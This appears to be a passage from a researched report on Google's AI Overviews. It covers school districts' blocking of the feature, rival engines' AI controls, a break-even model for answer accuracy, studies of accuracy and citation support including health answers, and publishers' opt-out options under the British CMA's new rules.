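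The Los Angeles school district, which enrols half a million pupils, had removed AI Overviews from its laptops by late November, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). The district made no announcement, and parents checked the change by filming their children's screens. According to TechSpot, the district probably used a third-party filter, since Google offers no setting to turn the summaries off. TechSpot also reports that Fairfax County in Virginia has developed plug-ins that remove them from the results. Google could break either method, by accident or on purpose, by changing how it builds its pages.

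Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Google's argument is that it had just moved a default from on to off, which is what critics of default-on design usually ask for. But Google bundled the AI answers with the links, so a school that wants only the links has to take both or have neither, and most schools will find it hard to manage without the links.

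The episode also suggests why Google might refuse to offer a switch that few individuals would use. One school district official can change the setting for hundreds of thousands of future customers, and employers, libraries and governments could do the same. Individuals tend to leave Google's default in place out of inertia, but administrators choose settings as part of their job.

### Engines that give users the choice

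Several smaller search engines give people a control over AI that Google does not. Consumer Reports points readers to DuckDuckGo, which lets people turn AI on or off before they search. The entries for Brave, Ecosia and Kagi describe their services in 2025 and may be out of date, since small engines change their settings often.

| Engine | How the AI answer appears | What the user can change | Main sources of income |
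|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Automatically, on queries that Google selects | The Web filter, one search at a time | Adverts |
| DuckDuckGo | Automatically, on some queries | How often it appears, including never | Adverts, mostly through Microsoft |
| Brave | Automatically, on many queries | A setting turns it off | Adverts, subscriptions and the sale of access to its index |
| Ecosia | Automatically, on some queries | A setting turns it off | Adverts, through Microsoft and Google |
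| Kagi | When the user asks, for example by ending the query with a question mark | The user decides each time | Subscriptions |

Kagi has the clearest link between its design and its income. It has no adverts and charges users a monthly fee, so each generated answer costs it money without bringing in any more. Generating answers only when users ask for them saves computing and pleases customers who are paying for a search engine that follows their instructions. Kagi's managers may simply prefer the design, so even here the financial motive is an inference.

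DuckDuckGo, Brave and Ecosia earn money from search adverts much as Google does, and AI answers threaten their clicks too, yet they let users switch the answers off. The difference is probably their position in the market. Most of their users left a default engine on purpose, often because they cared about privacy or control, and might leave again if the engine ignored their wishes. An off switch also brings a small engine publicity, because any article about how to avoid Google's AI answers may mention it. Google gains nothing comparable by offering one.

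All three ad-funded engines still show AI answers by default. Their designers accepted Google's argument for this and disagree with Google only about whether users should be able to turn the answers off. Google's lack of an off switch is therefore a more distinctive choice than its default.

The other large engines are closer to Google. Microsoft shows AI answers in Bing without waiting for users to ask, and in July 2024 it began testing a page that reversed its original layout by putting the generated answer in the main column and the links to the side. Microsoft had less to lose from a bold layout because it had a small share of the advertising market, though it has not given this as its reason.

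Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, moved faster than Google. It told investors that by the summer of 2025 more than half of its mobile results pages contained AI-generated content. Revenue from online advertising, its main source of income, fell 15% in the second quarter of that year. Rival apps and a weak Chinese economy may explain much of the fall, so it does not show that the AI answers reduced revenue. But Baidu kept expanding them as advertising revenue fell, which is consistent with it fearing the loss of users to chatbots more than the loss of a few quarters' advertising revenue.

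Naver, South Korea's leading search engine, introduced summaries called AI Briefing at the top of some results pages in March 2025. Naver also runs blogs, discussion forums and a large shopping service, and its summaries often draw on them. When somebody follows a source to a Naver blog or buys a product in a Naver shop, they stay on Naver, and the company may earn money from the visit. Putting an answer at the top therefore probably costs Naver less than it would cost an engine that draws only on other people's sites. Naver has not confirmed that this decided the layout, and Google has the same advantage on a smaller scale when an AI Overview cites YouTube.

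## How accurate must an answer be before it goes above the links?

People can't turn AI Overviews off, so the number of wrong answers they see depends on how confident Google must be before it shows an answer. Google says it wants "high confidence" but has never said how high. A simple model gives a minimum confidence, which is much higher for medical questions than for questions about films.

### The break-even point

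Suppose an engine has written an answer and must choose between showing it above the links and showing the links alone. A right answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one costs *h*, and the links alone are worth *v*. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, showing it is worth *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h* on average. That beats the links when:

p > (h + v) / (b + h)

The table below uses invented values. A right answer has a value of *b* = 1 to people, and the links alone have a value of *v* = 0.6 because they take longer to read.

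| Question | Cost of a wrong answer (h) | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed a film | 1 | 80% |
| Which heating system to buy | 5 | 93% |
| How much of a medicine to give a child | 20 | 98% |
| Whether two drugs are deadly together | 100 | 99.6% |

When *h* is 1, each right answer gains 0.4 over the links and each wrong one loses 1.6, so it takes four right answers to make up for one mistake. When *h* is 20, it takes about 52. Saving half a minute on a dosage question helps a parent little, but a wrong dose may put the child in hospital.

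The rule applies to each answer separately. An engine that is right 95% of the time could still show many answers that have only a 70% chance of being right, as long as it is almost always right on the rest. The engine also has to estimate *p*, and if it overestimates, it will show answers that should have stayed hidden.

### Who pays for a mistake

The formula gives the best decision for users only if the company counts the whole of *h*. If a family suffers a loss of 20 from a wrong dose and Google bears only 1 of it, Google's break-even point is 80%, while the family's is 98%. Google would then find it worthwhile to show an answer with a 90% chance of being right, even though that answer is worth −1.1 to the family on average, compared with 0.6 for the links.

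Google may never hear about such a mistake. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure it. The patient may also not connect the harm with a search.

Readers could protect themselves by checking the sources, but Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Google puts the warning "AI responses may include mistakes" under its answers, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google also says that AI Overviews tell people when they should seek expert advice. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accuses Google of playing down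 its warnings on medical answers.

Courts can hold the company liable for more of the harm its wrong answers cause. The Munich defamation ruling, which Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, does this for people whom an answer wrongly accuses. Google was contesting the ruling by mid-June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). But unlike a firm that finds a false claim about itself and knows whom to sue, a patient who followed bad advice may not know there is anything to sue over.

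Wrong answers also expose Google to public ridicule, mostly when they are absurd. Advice to eat rocks spreads more widely than a plausible mistake about a blood test, but more people are likely to act on the mistake.

### A billion answers a day

Google does not publish how many AI answers it shows. If it showed a billion a day and 1% were wrong, people would see ten million wrong answers a day, or about 7,000 a minute.

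The *New York Times* reached a much larger total. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about one in ten. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of the answers wrong. But this counts every search as if it had an AI answer. If 42% of searches have one, as Agarwal and Sen found among American desktop users, the figure falls to about 22 million. The true number is probably lower still, because the error rate comes from a test of difficult trivia questions.

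A large number of wrong answers does not alone show that the answers do more harm than good, since a billion searches with links alone would also leave many people misinformed. But at that scale, even very rare faults can happen every day. Google said in 2024 that it had found content that broke its policies, such as harmful or obscene text, on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. At a billion answers a day, that rate would allow up to about 140 cases daily. The rate does not cover ordinary factual mistakes, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

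### The errors of May 2024

Days after Google switched on AI Overviews across the United States, people began posting its bizarre answers on social media. One recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another gave a serious answer to "How many rocks should I eat?"

Google attributed the rocks answer to a data void. Almost nobody had asked the question before, and one of the few pages that discussed it was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. 9to5Google traced the glue answer to a Reddit comment that was about ten years old and clearly a joke. Google also admitted that its system had misread the language on web pages in a small number of cases.

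Google said that many of the screenshots were fakes, including ones of dangerous-looking answers about dogs in hot cars and smoking during pregnancy. It said AI Overviews generally do not make things up, because they show only what top web results support. It also said that they were about as accurate as featured snippets in its tests, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

Google then made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, used less satire, and relied less on posts by ordinary users where their advice could mislead. It also stopped showing AI Overviews for some queries where they had not helped, and tightened the triggering rules for health. 9to5Google reported that AI Overviews became much rarer for a time. However, the developer Colin McMillen later found that Google was still recommending the glue in a different way.

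Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) observed this filtering a year later in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. On 8 and 9 April 2025 they searched Google for 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, and human coders judged the answers. They found 1,272 visible AI Overviews and another 157 that Google had generated and then hidden, which were still in the code of the results pages. About 16% of the hidden answers were largely irrelevant to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Hidden answers agreed with the featured snippet on the same page in 31% of cases, compared with 67% for visible answers. Many of the hidden answers contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

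So Google applies some kind of threshold after writing an answer, and in this sample the answers it held back were worse than the ones it showed. But when a page had both an AI answer and a featured snippet, the two still conflicted a third of the time.

### How often the answers are right

Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models, ran the test behind the *New York Times* figures. It searched Google for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each AI Overview with the known answer, and people checked a small sample of its judgements. The Decoder reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

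Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and contains wrong answers. It preferred a version that its staff had checked, with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other, so the choice of version probably makes little difference. The objection about realistic searches is fairer, since OpenAI designed the questions to be hard.

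Oumi's method may also have made Google look worse than it is. When a search brought up no AI Overview, Oumi's software tried again several times, so it may have graded some answers that a person searching once would not have seen, perhaps because Google had too little confidence in them. But the grading may have favored Google, because GPT-5 judged only whether the question was answered correctly. An AI Overview could name the correct film director, get the year wrong and still count as correct.

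A score of 91% is well above the 80% the model requires for low-stakes questions such as those about films, so on these figures AI Overviews are accurate enough to go above the links for most trivia. That score would fall short of the 98% needed for a question about a child's medicine, but a trivia test doesn't measure how often AI Overviews get such questions right.

### Whether the cited pages support the text

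A true statement is hard to check if the linked page does not contain it. Oumi used its own AI model, HallOumi++, to compare each claim with the passages Google cited. Only 39% of the AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Answers were more accurate with Gemini 3 than with Gemini 2, but unsupported claims were more common.

Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews on their trending searches into claims and had Grok, a language model from xAI, compare each one with the text of the cited pages. Two people independently reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, and the final human judgement matched 98 of them. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied health questions with an earlier version of Oumi's checker. They compared 100 of its verdicts with human ones, found it too strict, and raised their estimate.

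| Measured by | What was checked | Grader | Date | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Claims in answers to SimpleQA questions | HallOumi++ | Early 2026 | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in 7,491 answers to trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | March to April 2026 | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements in answers to health questions | HallOumi | September 2026 | 56.7% (47.1% before correction) |

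Part of the gap comes from differences between the graders. Oumi's model saw only the passages Google had highlighted, while Grok read the full text of every cited page and so had more chances to find support. The questions also differed. Many of the trending searches were about sport or entertainment, where the cited page often states the answer outright, while the health questions were long and complicated.

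For everyday searches, the most useful estimate is Xu and colleagues' finding that 11.0% of claims were unsupported, though it is probably a little high. Their software could not read social media posts or videos. If those sources had supported every unsupported claim in the answers that cited them, the share would have been about 5.3%. Weather pages also change by the hour, so an accurate temperature could look wrong by the time the software opened the page.

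Most of the unsupported claims, 7.0% of all claims, did not appear on any page Google cited. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. Contradicting a cited page is the worst of the three for readers, because the link makes the false claim look well founded.

### Health answers

In January 2026 The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that an AI Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. These patients often struggle to keep their weight up, and experts called the advice "really dangerous". The newspaper also searched for the normal range for liver blood tests. According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, the AI Overview gave many numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. People with serious liver disease could conclude that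 their results were normal.

Google withdrew some of the summaries within days, as Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. The removals covered particular queries about liver tests, and slightly reworded versions could still bring up an AI Overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google said it does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context. Removing summaries query by query leaves people exposed to the same mistake when they word a search differently, and Google had said in 2024 that it avoided this approach.

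Journalists' examples show that dangerous answers exist, but not how common they are. Hu and colleagues measured how often answers to questions about pregnancy and baby care disagreed. On 322 pages with both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, coders found that 32.3% of the pairs were inconsistent. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", made up only 1.8%. Most of the others gave different numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts. The coders did not decide which answer was right, so this is not an error rate. But it makes Google's comparison with featured snippets less reassuring, because if two equally accurate features often disagree, both must be wrong or incomplete fairly often.

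The researchers also found that only 11% of the AI Overviews advised people to consult a doctor or another professional. Many of the questions may not have needed such advice, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which ones do.

Agnoli and colleagues ran the largest test of health answers, between 16 and 18 September 2026, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench. OpenAI published this set of realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. AI Overviews appeared for nearly all the questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marked each answer against the doctors' criteria. In a sample of 3,000 earlier judgements, it had agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with one another.

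The answers earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so an answer could score badly without saying anything false, and the scores are a limited measure of wrong answers. Doctors wrote the criteria for chatbot replies, which are usually longer than an AI Overview.

The closest figure to the model's *1 − p* is the share of answers that made harmful claims. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews for those questions made at least one. One advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Even if no other AI Overview made such a claim, the rate across all the answers would be about 13%. Some of the claims were probably minor, but the rate would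 have to fall a long way to meet a 98% standard.

The AI Overview did better on emergencies, sending the person to medical care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of the 413 questions that called for urgent referral. It failed to do so in about 21.

The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words, much longer than a typical search, but the main results held for single questions of 44 words or fewer. Google also says that AI answers encourage longer and more complex questions. The results predate Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so current answers may be better.

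Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that citation support was highest for health, at 94.8%. But only 74 of their AI Overviews were about health, and trending health searches are often about something in the news.

### Where the mistakes come from

An answer can go wrong because the engine retrieves a weak page. Agnoli and colleagues found that commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline appeared more often among the pages AI Overviews cited than among the top five ordinary results, while academic and government sites appeared less often. The cited pages scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, though the differences were small. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for health and politics, but they rated whole websites rather than individual pages, and they compared the cited sites with the entire first page of results, which includes many social media posts.

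In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues asked Google what each of a long list of American politicians was known for. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sites, classed 11.4% of the sources in the AI Overviews as low or medium in credibility, compared with 10.6% in the ordinary results. Its ratings covered only about half of the sources, and a gap this small would rarely change what a reader learns.

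A model can also misread a good page. Xu and colleagues report that one AI Overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, although the pages it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Better sources would not prevent this kind of error, which may be why answers with more credible sources were hardly more faithful to them.

AI Overviews still presented jokes as fact after the changes of 2024. On 19 December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" hours before the fight, and the AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Spammers can exploit the same weakness by planting a false customer service number on pages that have little competition.

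The boxing query also falsely assumed that the fight was over, and a question about how many rocks to eat assumes that some number is right. An engine that tries to answer such a question as asked may accept the assumption when correcting it would be more useful. Australian researchers found that AI Overviews reinforced some conspiracy theories (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026, *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*). The article describes a person who overhears a claim on a bus that the council plans restrictions under "15-minute cities" and then looks it up. People often search for a rumour because they do not know whether to believe it.

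Loaded wording does not always sway the answer. Hu and colleagues asked 157 yes-or-no questions in neutral, "safe" and "unsafe" versions, such as whether it is unsafe for infants to have juice. All three versions produced an AI Overview for 118 of the questions, and the researchers found no sign that those answers leaned towards the wording.

Some claims may not come from any web page. Agnoli and colleagues describe a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. Answers without citations scored about as well on the doctors' criteria as those with them. The researchers suggest that the model may write partly from what it learned in training, or may write first and look for matching pages afterwards. Either would fit poorly with Google's claim that its answers contain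 only what top web results support, but the researchers could not tell from the test which was happening.

Some questions have no right answer, so the model's *p* does not apply to them. Grossman and colleagues asked Google 1,000 debate questions, including whether governments should restrict meat eating to reduce global warming. A third of the AI Overviews opened with yes or no.

### How well people would do with the links

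Google defends AI Overviews by saying that the vast majority are accurate and that the viral mistakes came from very rare queries. Accuracy on most queries matters less if the remaining errors fall on dangerous subjects. Rare queries also add up across billions of searches.

Its better argument is that other parts of Search have the same problems. People who use ordinary links also find jokes, outdated pages and bad medical advice. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results, and neither did the health researchers.

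The model can take this into account. Suppose that people who read the links reach the right answer with a chance *q*, and that the reading costs them effort worth *c*. With *b* still at 1, the links are worth *q* − (1 − *q*) × *h* − *c*, and the AI answer should go on top when:

p > q − c / (1 + h)

If *q* is 90%, *c* is 0.2 and *h* is 1, the links are worth 0.6 and the answer needs to be 80% accurate, as before. If *h* rises to 20 and people still find the right answer through the links 90% of the time, the AI answer needs to be only 89% accurate. The earlier figure of 98% for a child's medicine assumed that the links were still worth 0.6, which is true only if people who use them get the dose right 99% of the time.

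That may be realistic for a common medicine, when a health service's page is near the top and gives the dose in a table. It is less likely for a rare combination of symptoms, where someone might open three pages and misunderstand all of them. Because the stakes are high in both cases, the effort saved makes up for very little lost accuracy. An AI answer about a film can be ten percentage points less accurate than the links and still be worth showing first, but one about a child's medicine can be at most one point less accurate.

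## Why could publishers not simply opt out, and what is changing?

Until 2026 publishers could keep their pages out of Google's AI answers only by giving up some or all of their visitors from ordinary search. Google has since added a separate opt-out, and the British competition regulator now requires one. But a publisher that opts out alone gets few visitors back, because Google can write the answer from other sites.

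### One crawler for search and AI

Google collects most web pages with a single crawler, Googlebot. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), Google uses those pages for organic results, AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app, and to develop the models behind them. A site that blocked Googlebot to avoid AI answers would therefore also lose its ordinary visitors from Google. Matt Rogerson of the *Financial Times* called this an "unenviable choice", as quoted in Tobitt's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (2025).

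Google offered some narrower controls, but none of the first three in this table removed a page from AI answers without harming its organic result.

| Control | What it stops | What happens in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| noindex | Any appearance in Google Search, including AI answers | The page disappears |
| nosnippet | Use of the page's text in AI answers and in previews | The link stays but loses the text beneath it |
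| Google-Extended | Use in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses that build on its models | Nothing changes, and AI Overviews can still use the page |
| Search Console switch (from June 2026) | Use in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | Nothing changes |

The preview text that nosnippet removes helps people decide whether to click. In 2019 Google reported that visits to news publishers fell by 45% in an experiment that cut search previews down to the publication's title, the address and video thumbnails. Google was campaigning against a European copyright reform at the time and wanted to show that previews were valuable to publishers. The CMA now uses the figure as evidence that publishers would lose too many visits by using nosnippet for it to count as a real choice.

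Suppose a site would get 100 visits from Google if AI Overviews did not exist. It gets about 84 with them, going by Agarwal and Sen's field experiment. If using the nosnippet control then reduced those visits by 45%, the site would have about 46 left, and the AI Overview would still appear, written from other sites' pages. Publishers can also apply the control to part of a page, which should lose them fewer visits, but Google can then use the rest.

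Google-Extended is an instruction that a site puts in its robots.txt file, where websites tell crawlers what they may do. It is not a general opt-out from AI. Tobitt reports that at the antitrust hearing in 2025, a Justice Department lawyer asked Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, whether Google's search division could train on content that publishers had opted out of training. Collins replied, "Correct – for use in search."

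Google-Extended now seems to cover training of the models that write AI answers in Search. Google's current documentation directs site owners to it if they want to limit that training, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. The control cannot undo past training, though. Google told the CMA that removing content from an already trained model would not be feasible.

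### The options Google considered in 2024

Before AI Overviews launched, Google had discussed giving publishers more choice. Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024), an internal presentation dated 12 April, about a month before the American launch, sets out six options. "SGE" stands for Search Generative Experience, the trial version of AI Overviews. Chetna Bindra, a product manager, prepared the presentation, which became exhibit PXR0026 in the antitrust case.

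| Option | What it would have meant for publishers |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change: they could limit how Google displayed their content or leave the index |
| 2 | No new control, but Google would make clear that nosnippet limits more than display |
| 3 | They could keep sections of their content out of indexing, training and display |
| 4 | They could stay out of features that answer questions directly and keep their previews and ranking |
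| 5 | They could keep their content from appearing in SGE, but Google would still train on it |
| 6 | They could stop Google from using their content to ground SGE's answers |

Labels beside the list mark some options as a "hard red line", "for discussion" or "likely unstable", and press accounts disagree about which label belongs to which option. NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, a Bloomberg report from May 2025, describes the red line as a rule that sites must supply content to the AI features in order to appear in search. Tobitt applies "hard red line" to Option 6 and "likely unstable" to Option 1, while Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) applies "likely unstable" to Option 2.

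The order of the options supports Tobitt's reading. They run from no new control to a separate opt-out from grounding, so a red line makes most sense at the last one. If that is right, Google ruled out less than Bloomberg's account implies. It could have chosen Option 5 but did not, and that option would also have let sites stay out of AI answers without leaving search.

Bindra recommended Option 2 as the minimum position. The recommendation was for Google to "silently update, no public announcement", and to make clear that nosnippet affected more than display. Staff should not say that nosnippet opted publishers out of training, and preferably not that it opted them out of grounding, because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetization". According to a note added after a meeting, there might be some flexibility on that last point.

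The presentation does not specify who would make money from grounding, but publishers might charge for it. A publisher that can withdraw its pages from AI answers can ask for payment to put them back. Brooke Hartley Moy, who runs a start-up that works with publishers, told Bloomberg that Google had taken away one of their key bargaining chips.

Google told Bloomberg that the document was "an early-stage list of options in an evolving space" and did not reflect feasibility or actual decisions. It was a discussion paper, but AI Overviews launched the next month with no new control for publishers. By November, Google was advising publishers who objected to use nosnippet, much as Bindra had recommended. The document is therefore good evidence that Google knew of alternatives, but weaker evidence of why it rejected them.

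Google's public explanation was technical. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, testified in May 2025 that letting publishers choose between AI features would require a separate model for each feature on the page, adding "enormous complexity". She was responding to a Justice Department proposal to let publishers opt out separately for each model and each product. The News/Media Alliance (2025), a trade association for more than 2,200 publishers, had told the court that it had a direct interest in the remedy. Judge Mehta did not include the opt-outs in his remedies.

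A single switch for all the AI features takes less work than what Reid described. In February 2026 a senior Google executive still called such a switch a huge engineering project, according to PPC Land, but Google began testing one less than four months later.

### Why leaving alone gains little

Suppose ten gardening sites are equally good sources on lawn weeds, and people make 1,000 searches on the subject. In the field experiment, 1,000 searches led to about 610 clicks on other websites without an AI Overview and 380 with one, including about 30 on links inside the answer. If the ten sites share the clicks equally, each site's visits depend on whether it opts out and whether the others do.

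| | The other nine stay in AI answers | The other nine leave |
|---|---|---|
| This site stays | 38 | 65 |
| This site leaves | 35 | 61 |

If one site leaves, Google writes the answer from the other nine. The site loses its three clicks from inside the answer and gets nothing in return. If the other nine leave, the tenth can supply the whole answer and collect all 30 clicks from it, in addition to its 35 ordinary ones. So each site does better by staying, whatever the others do. But if all ten left, each would get 61 visits instead of 38.

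The figure of 65 holds only if Google would publish an answer based on a single site. Otherwise, the last site gets 61 either way and has no reason to hold out. But popular subjects have far more than ten sites, so the web is unlikely to get close to that point. Publishers who organised a joint boycott might also break competition law.

Agarwal and Sen reach the same conclusion from their own data. They argue that a publisher is unlikely to get much traffic from a page with an AI Overview, whether it opts out or not, because the answer keeps people from clicking.

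Opting out may still help a site that has something nobody else has. If a magazine tests 20 lawn spreaders, Google needs the magazine's page to summarise the results, so withdrawing the page may bring readers back. But the protection is limited, because other sites can report which spreader won, and Google can use their pages.

Google loses little when any one publisher opts out, but benefits greatly from having them all. The CMA considered whether opt-outs would make AI answers worse for users and thought the risk small, since Google's index is so large that it could probably find substitutes. Most publishers therefore have little bargaining power. The CMA expected Google to make deals with the few publishers it would struggle to replace.

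### What publishers say they have lost

Publishers' figures are mostly larger than the field experiment would suggest. The Keyword cites data from Press Gazette and Chartbeat, a firm that measures audiences for publishers, showing that Google traffic to publishers worldwide fell by roughly a third in the year to November 2025. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, says that by the end of 2024 its affiliate revenue, the commission it earns when readers buy through its links, had fallen by more than a third from its peak. The founder of a Berlin guide for foreign residents said in May 2026 that AI Overviews had reduced the site's traffic by 70%, according to PPC Land.

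These publishers have an interest in showing large losses, since many want payment from Google and Penske is suing it. The figures may be accurate, but they do not isolate the effect of AI answers. In the field experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks by about 16% across all searches, which would explain only half of a fall of one third. Some readers may have moved to chatbots or video apps, and Google changed its rankings over the same period. The American election made autumn 2024 unusually busy for news, so the following autumn would have looked weak anyway.

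The Berlin guide's 70% loss is more plausible than it first looks. People moving to a new country ask practical questions, such as how to register an address or find a doctor, and questions like these trigger AI Overviews. A site that depends on them will lose far more than a typical site, although 70% is well above the average effect even on searches that show an AI answer.

The harm from a fall in search clicks also depends on how heavily a publisher relies on Google. Impress and the Independent Media Association told the CMA that search brings some publishers up to 90% of their traffic. Among 13 news publishers that gave the CMA data, Google Search and Discover supplied 37% of visits that came from other online services. At that share, a 16% fall in those clicks would cut a publisher's referrals by about 6%.

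Google has a better measurement than any of these. The CMA disclosed that Google had run a randomised experiment in which publishers' sites got fewer clicks from results pages with an AI Overview. The CMA withheld the size of the fall as confidential, but indicated that it was smaller across all searches, partly because AI Overviews appear on only a minority of them. That would fit Google's claim in 2025 that total clicks were roughly stable.

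### Whether publishers are producing less

Suppose a gardening site pays £300 for a guide to lawn weeds and earns 2p per visit, so the guide needs 15,000 visits to cover its cost. Without AI answers it would get 17,000, of which 10,000 come from Google. If clicks from Google fall by 16%, the guide gets 15,400 visits and makes £8 profit. If they fall by 38%, as they did in the experiment on searches with an AI Overview, it gets 13,200 and loses £36. The site may survive, but it has no reason to commission another guide like it.

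Google needs those guides too, because its answers draw on them. But it benefits from AI answers now, while the harm from missing guides would appear over several years and affect every company that uses the web. Even if Google showed fewer AI answers to keep gardening sites in business, ChatGPT could still read the same guides. Old pages will also remain useful for a long time for questions whose answers don't change, such as how long to boil an egg. The first answers to suffer would be those that need fresh reporting, such as the price of heat pumps this winter.

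The CMA argued that publishers' lack of choice can restrict their investment in new content, especially news, but nobody has yet shown that this is happening. The CMA's evidence was indirect. It cited publishers' own statements and a 2018 report that linked earlier falls in newspaper revenue to cuts in frontline journalism. One publisher estimated that it would lose about £5 million a year if it lost all its organic traffic, which has not happened. The evidence did not include a comparison of what publishers produced before and after AI answers arrived.

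In the only measurement of output that researchers have reported, Reddit had more comments after AI Overviews launched, not fewer. But Reddit's contributors write for free, so a fall in advertising revenue would not stop them as it might stop a newspaper. Counting new pages across the web would not help much either, because language models have made pages so easy to produce. A better test would compare how much original work publishers commission on subjects where AI answers are common and where they are rare.

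### Google's new opt-out

On 3 June 2026 Google began testing a switch in Search Console that lets site owners opt out of AI features, starting with some in Britain. By 31 August all websites worldwide had it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). A site that opts out gets no links in AI features, and Google stops using its pages as sources for the answers, usually within a day or two. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that the choice will not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in Search.

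The switch removes the penalty that came with nosnippet, but sites still have the same incentive to stay in the AI features. A site that leaves still has an AI answer above its link, and it loses whatever visitors those features were sending. One site that tried leaving put that loss at 21% of its clicks from Google.

The AI features are on by default for every site. Many sites will probably leave them on, and small publishers are the least likely to notice the opt-out switch. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, had asked the CMA to require publishers' express consent instead. Google would then have had to persuade publishers to join, and those that did nothing would have stayed out.

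The switch also covers everything registered under one Search Console entry, so the owner of a large site cannot yet apply it to single pages. Owners have had to decide without click figures for the AI features, as PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* points out.

### What the British rules require

Most of the CMA's publisher rules came into force on 3 December 2026. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) turns Google's promises into legal duties and goes further. Google must let publishers withhold content from model training and fine-tuning as well as from grounding. It may not get round an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to copy the site. It may still use open-source datasets, which publishers fear will let withdrawn articles back in. It must report clicks as well as appearances, and label visits from AI features so that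 publishers can judge the quality of those visits for themselves.

The rules cover anything Google shows to people in Britain, wherever the publisher is based. An American newspaper can therefore withhold its articles from AI answers that British readers see, and Google is not allowed to punish it in the rankings elsewhere.

By 3 March 2027 Google must also let publishers withdraw individual pages and directories. This may matter more than the site-wide switch, because publishers with a few pages that Google cannot replace have the most to gain from leaving. The magazine could withdraw its test of lawn spreaders and leave its ordinary gardening advice in. Google objected that it would have to repeatedly recrawl pages to check their status, at a cost to itself and publishers, and that users would get inconsistent answers. The CMA saw no evidence that Google would need to crawl more.

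A second set of rules, on fair ranking, takes effect on 17 December. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank organic results, including those inside AI features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google may not treat a site differently for opting out of AI or for buying adverts, according to TechHelp's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*.

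Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, but the CMA decided against requiring this. With two crawlers, a site could block the AI one itself instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. The CMA replied that it would still have to check how Google used the pages internally. Google put the cost at over £150 million a year, or roughly a tenth of 1% of what its search business earns. Google could afford that, but the CMA's rules oblige it to choose the less burdensome of two equally effective measures.

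It also declined to require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers had warned that some sites would accept AI Mode only to stay in AI Overviews. Google replied that the two were becoming a single experience, though if so, that is partly because Google spent 2026 combining them.

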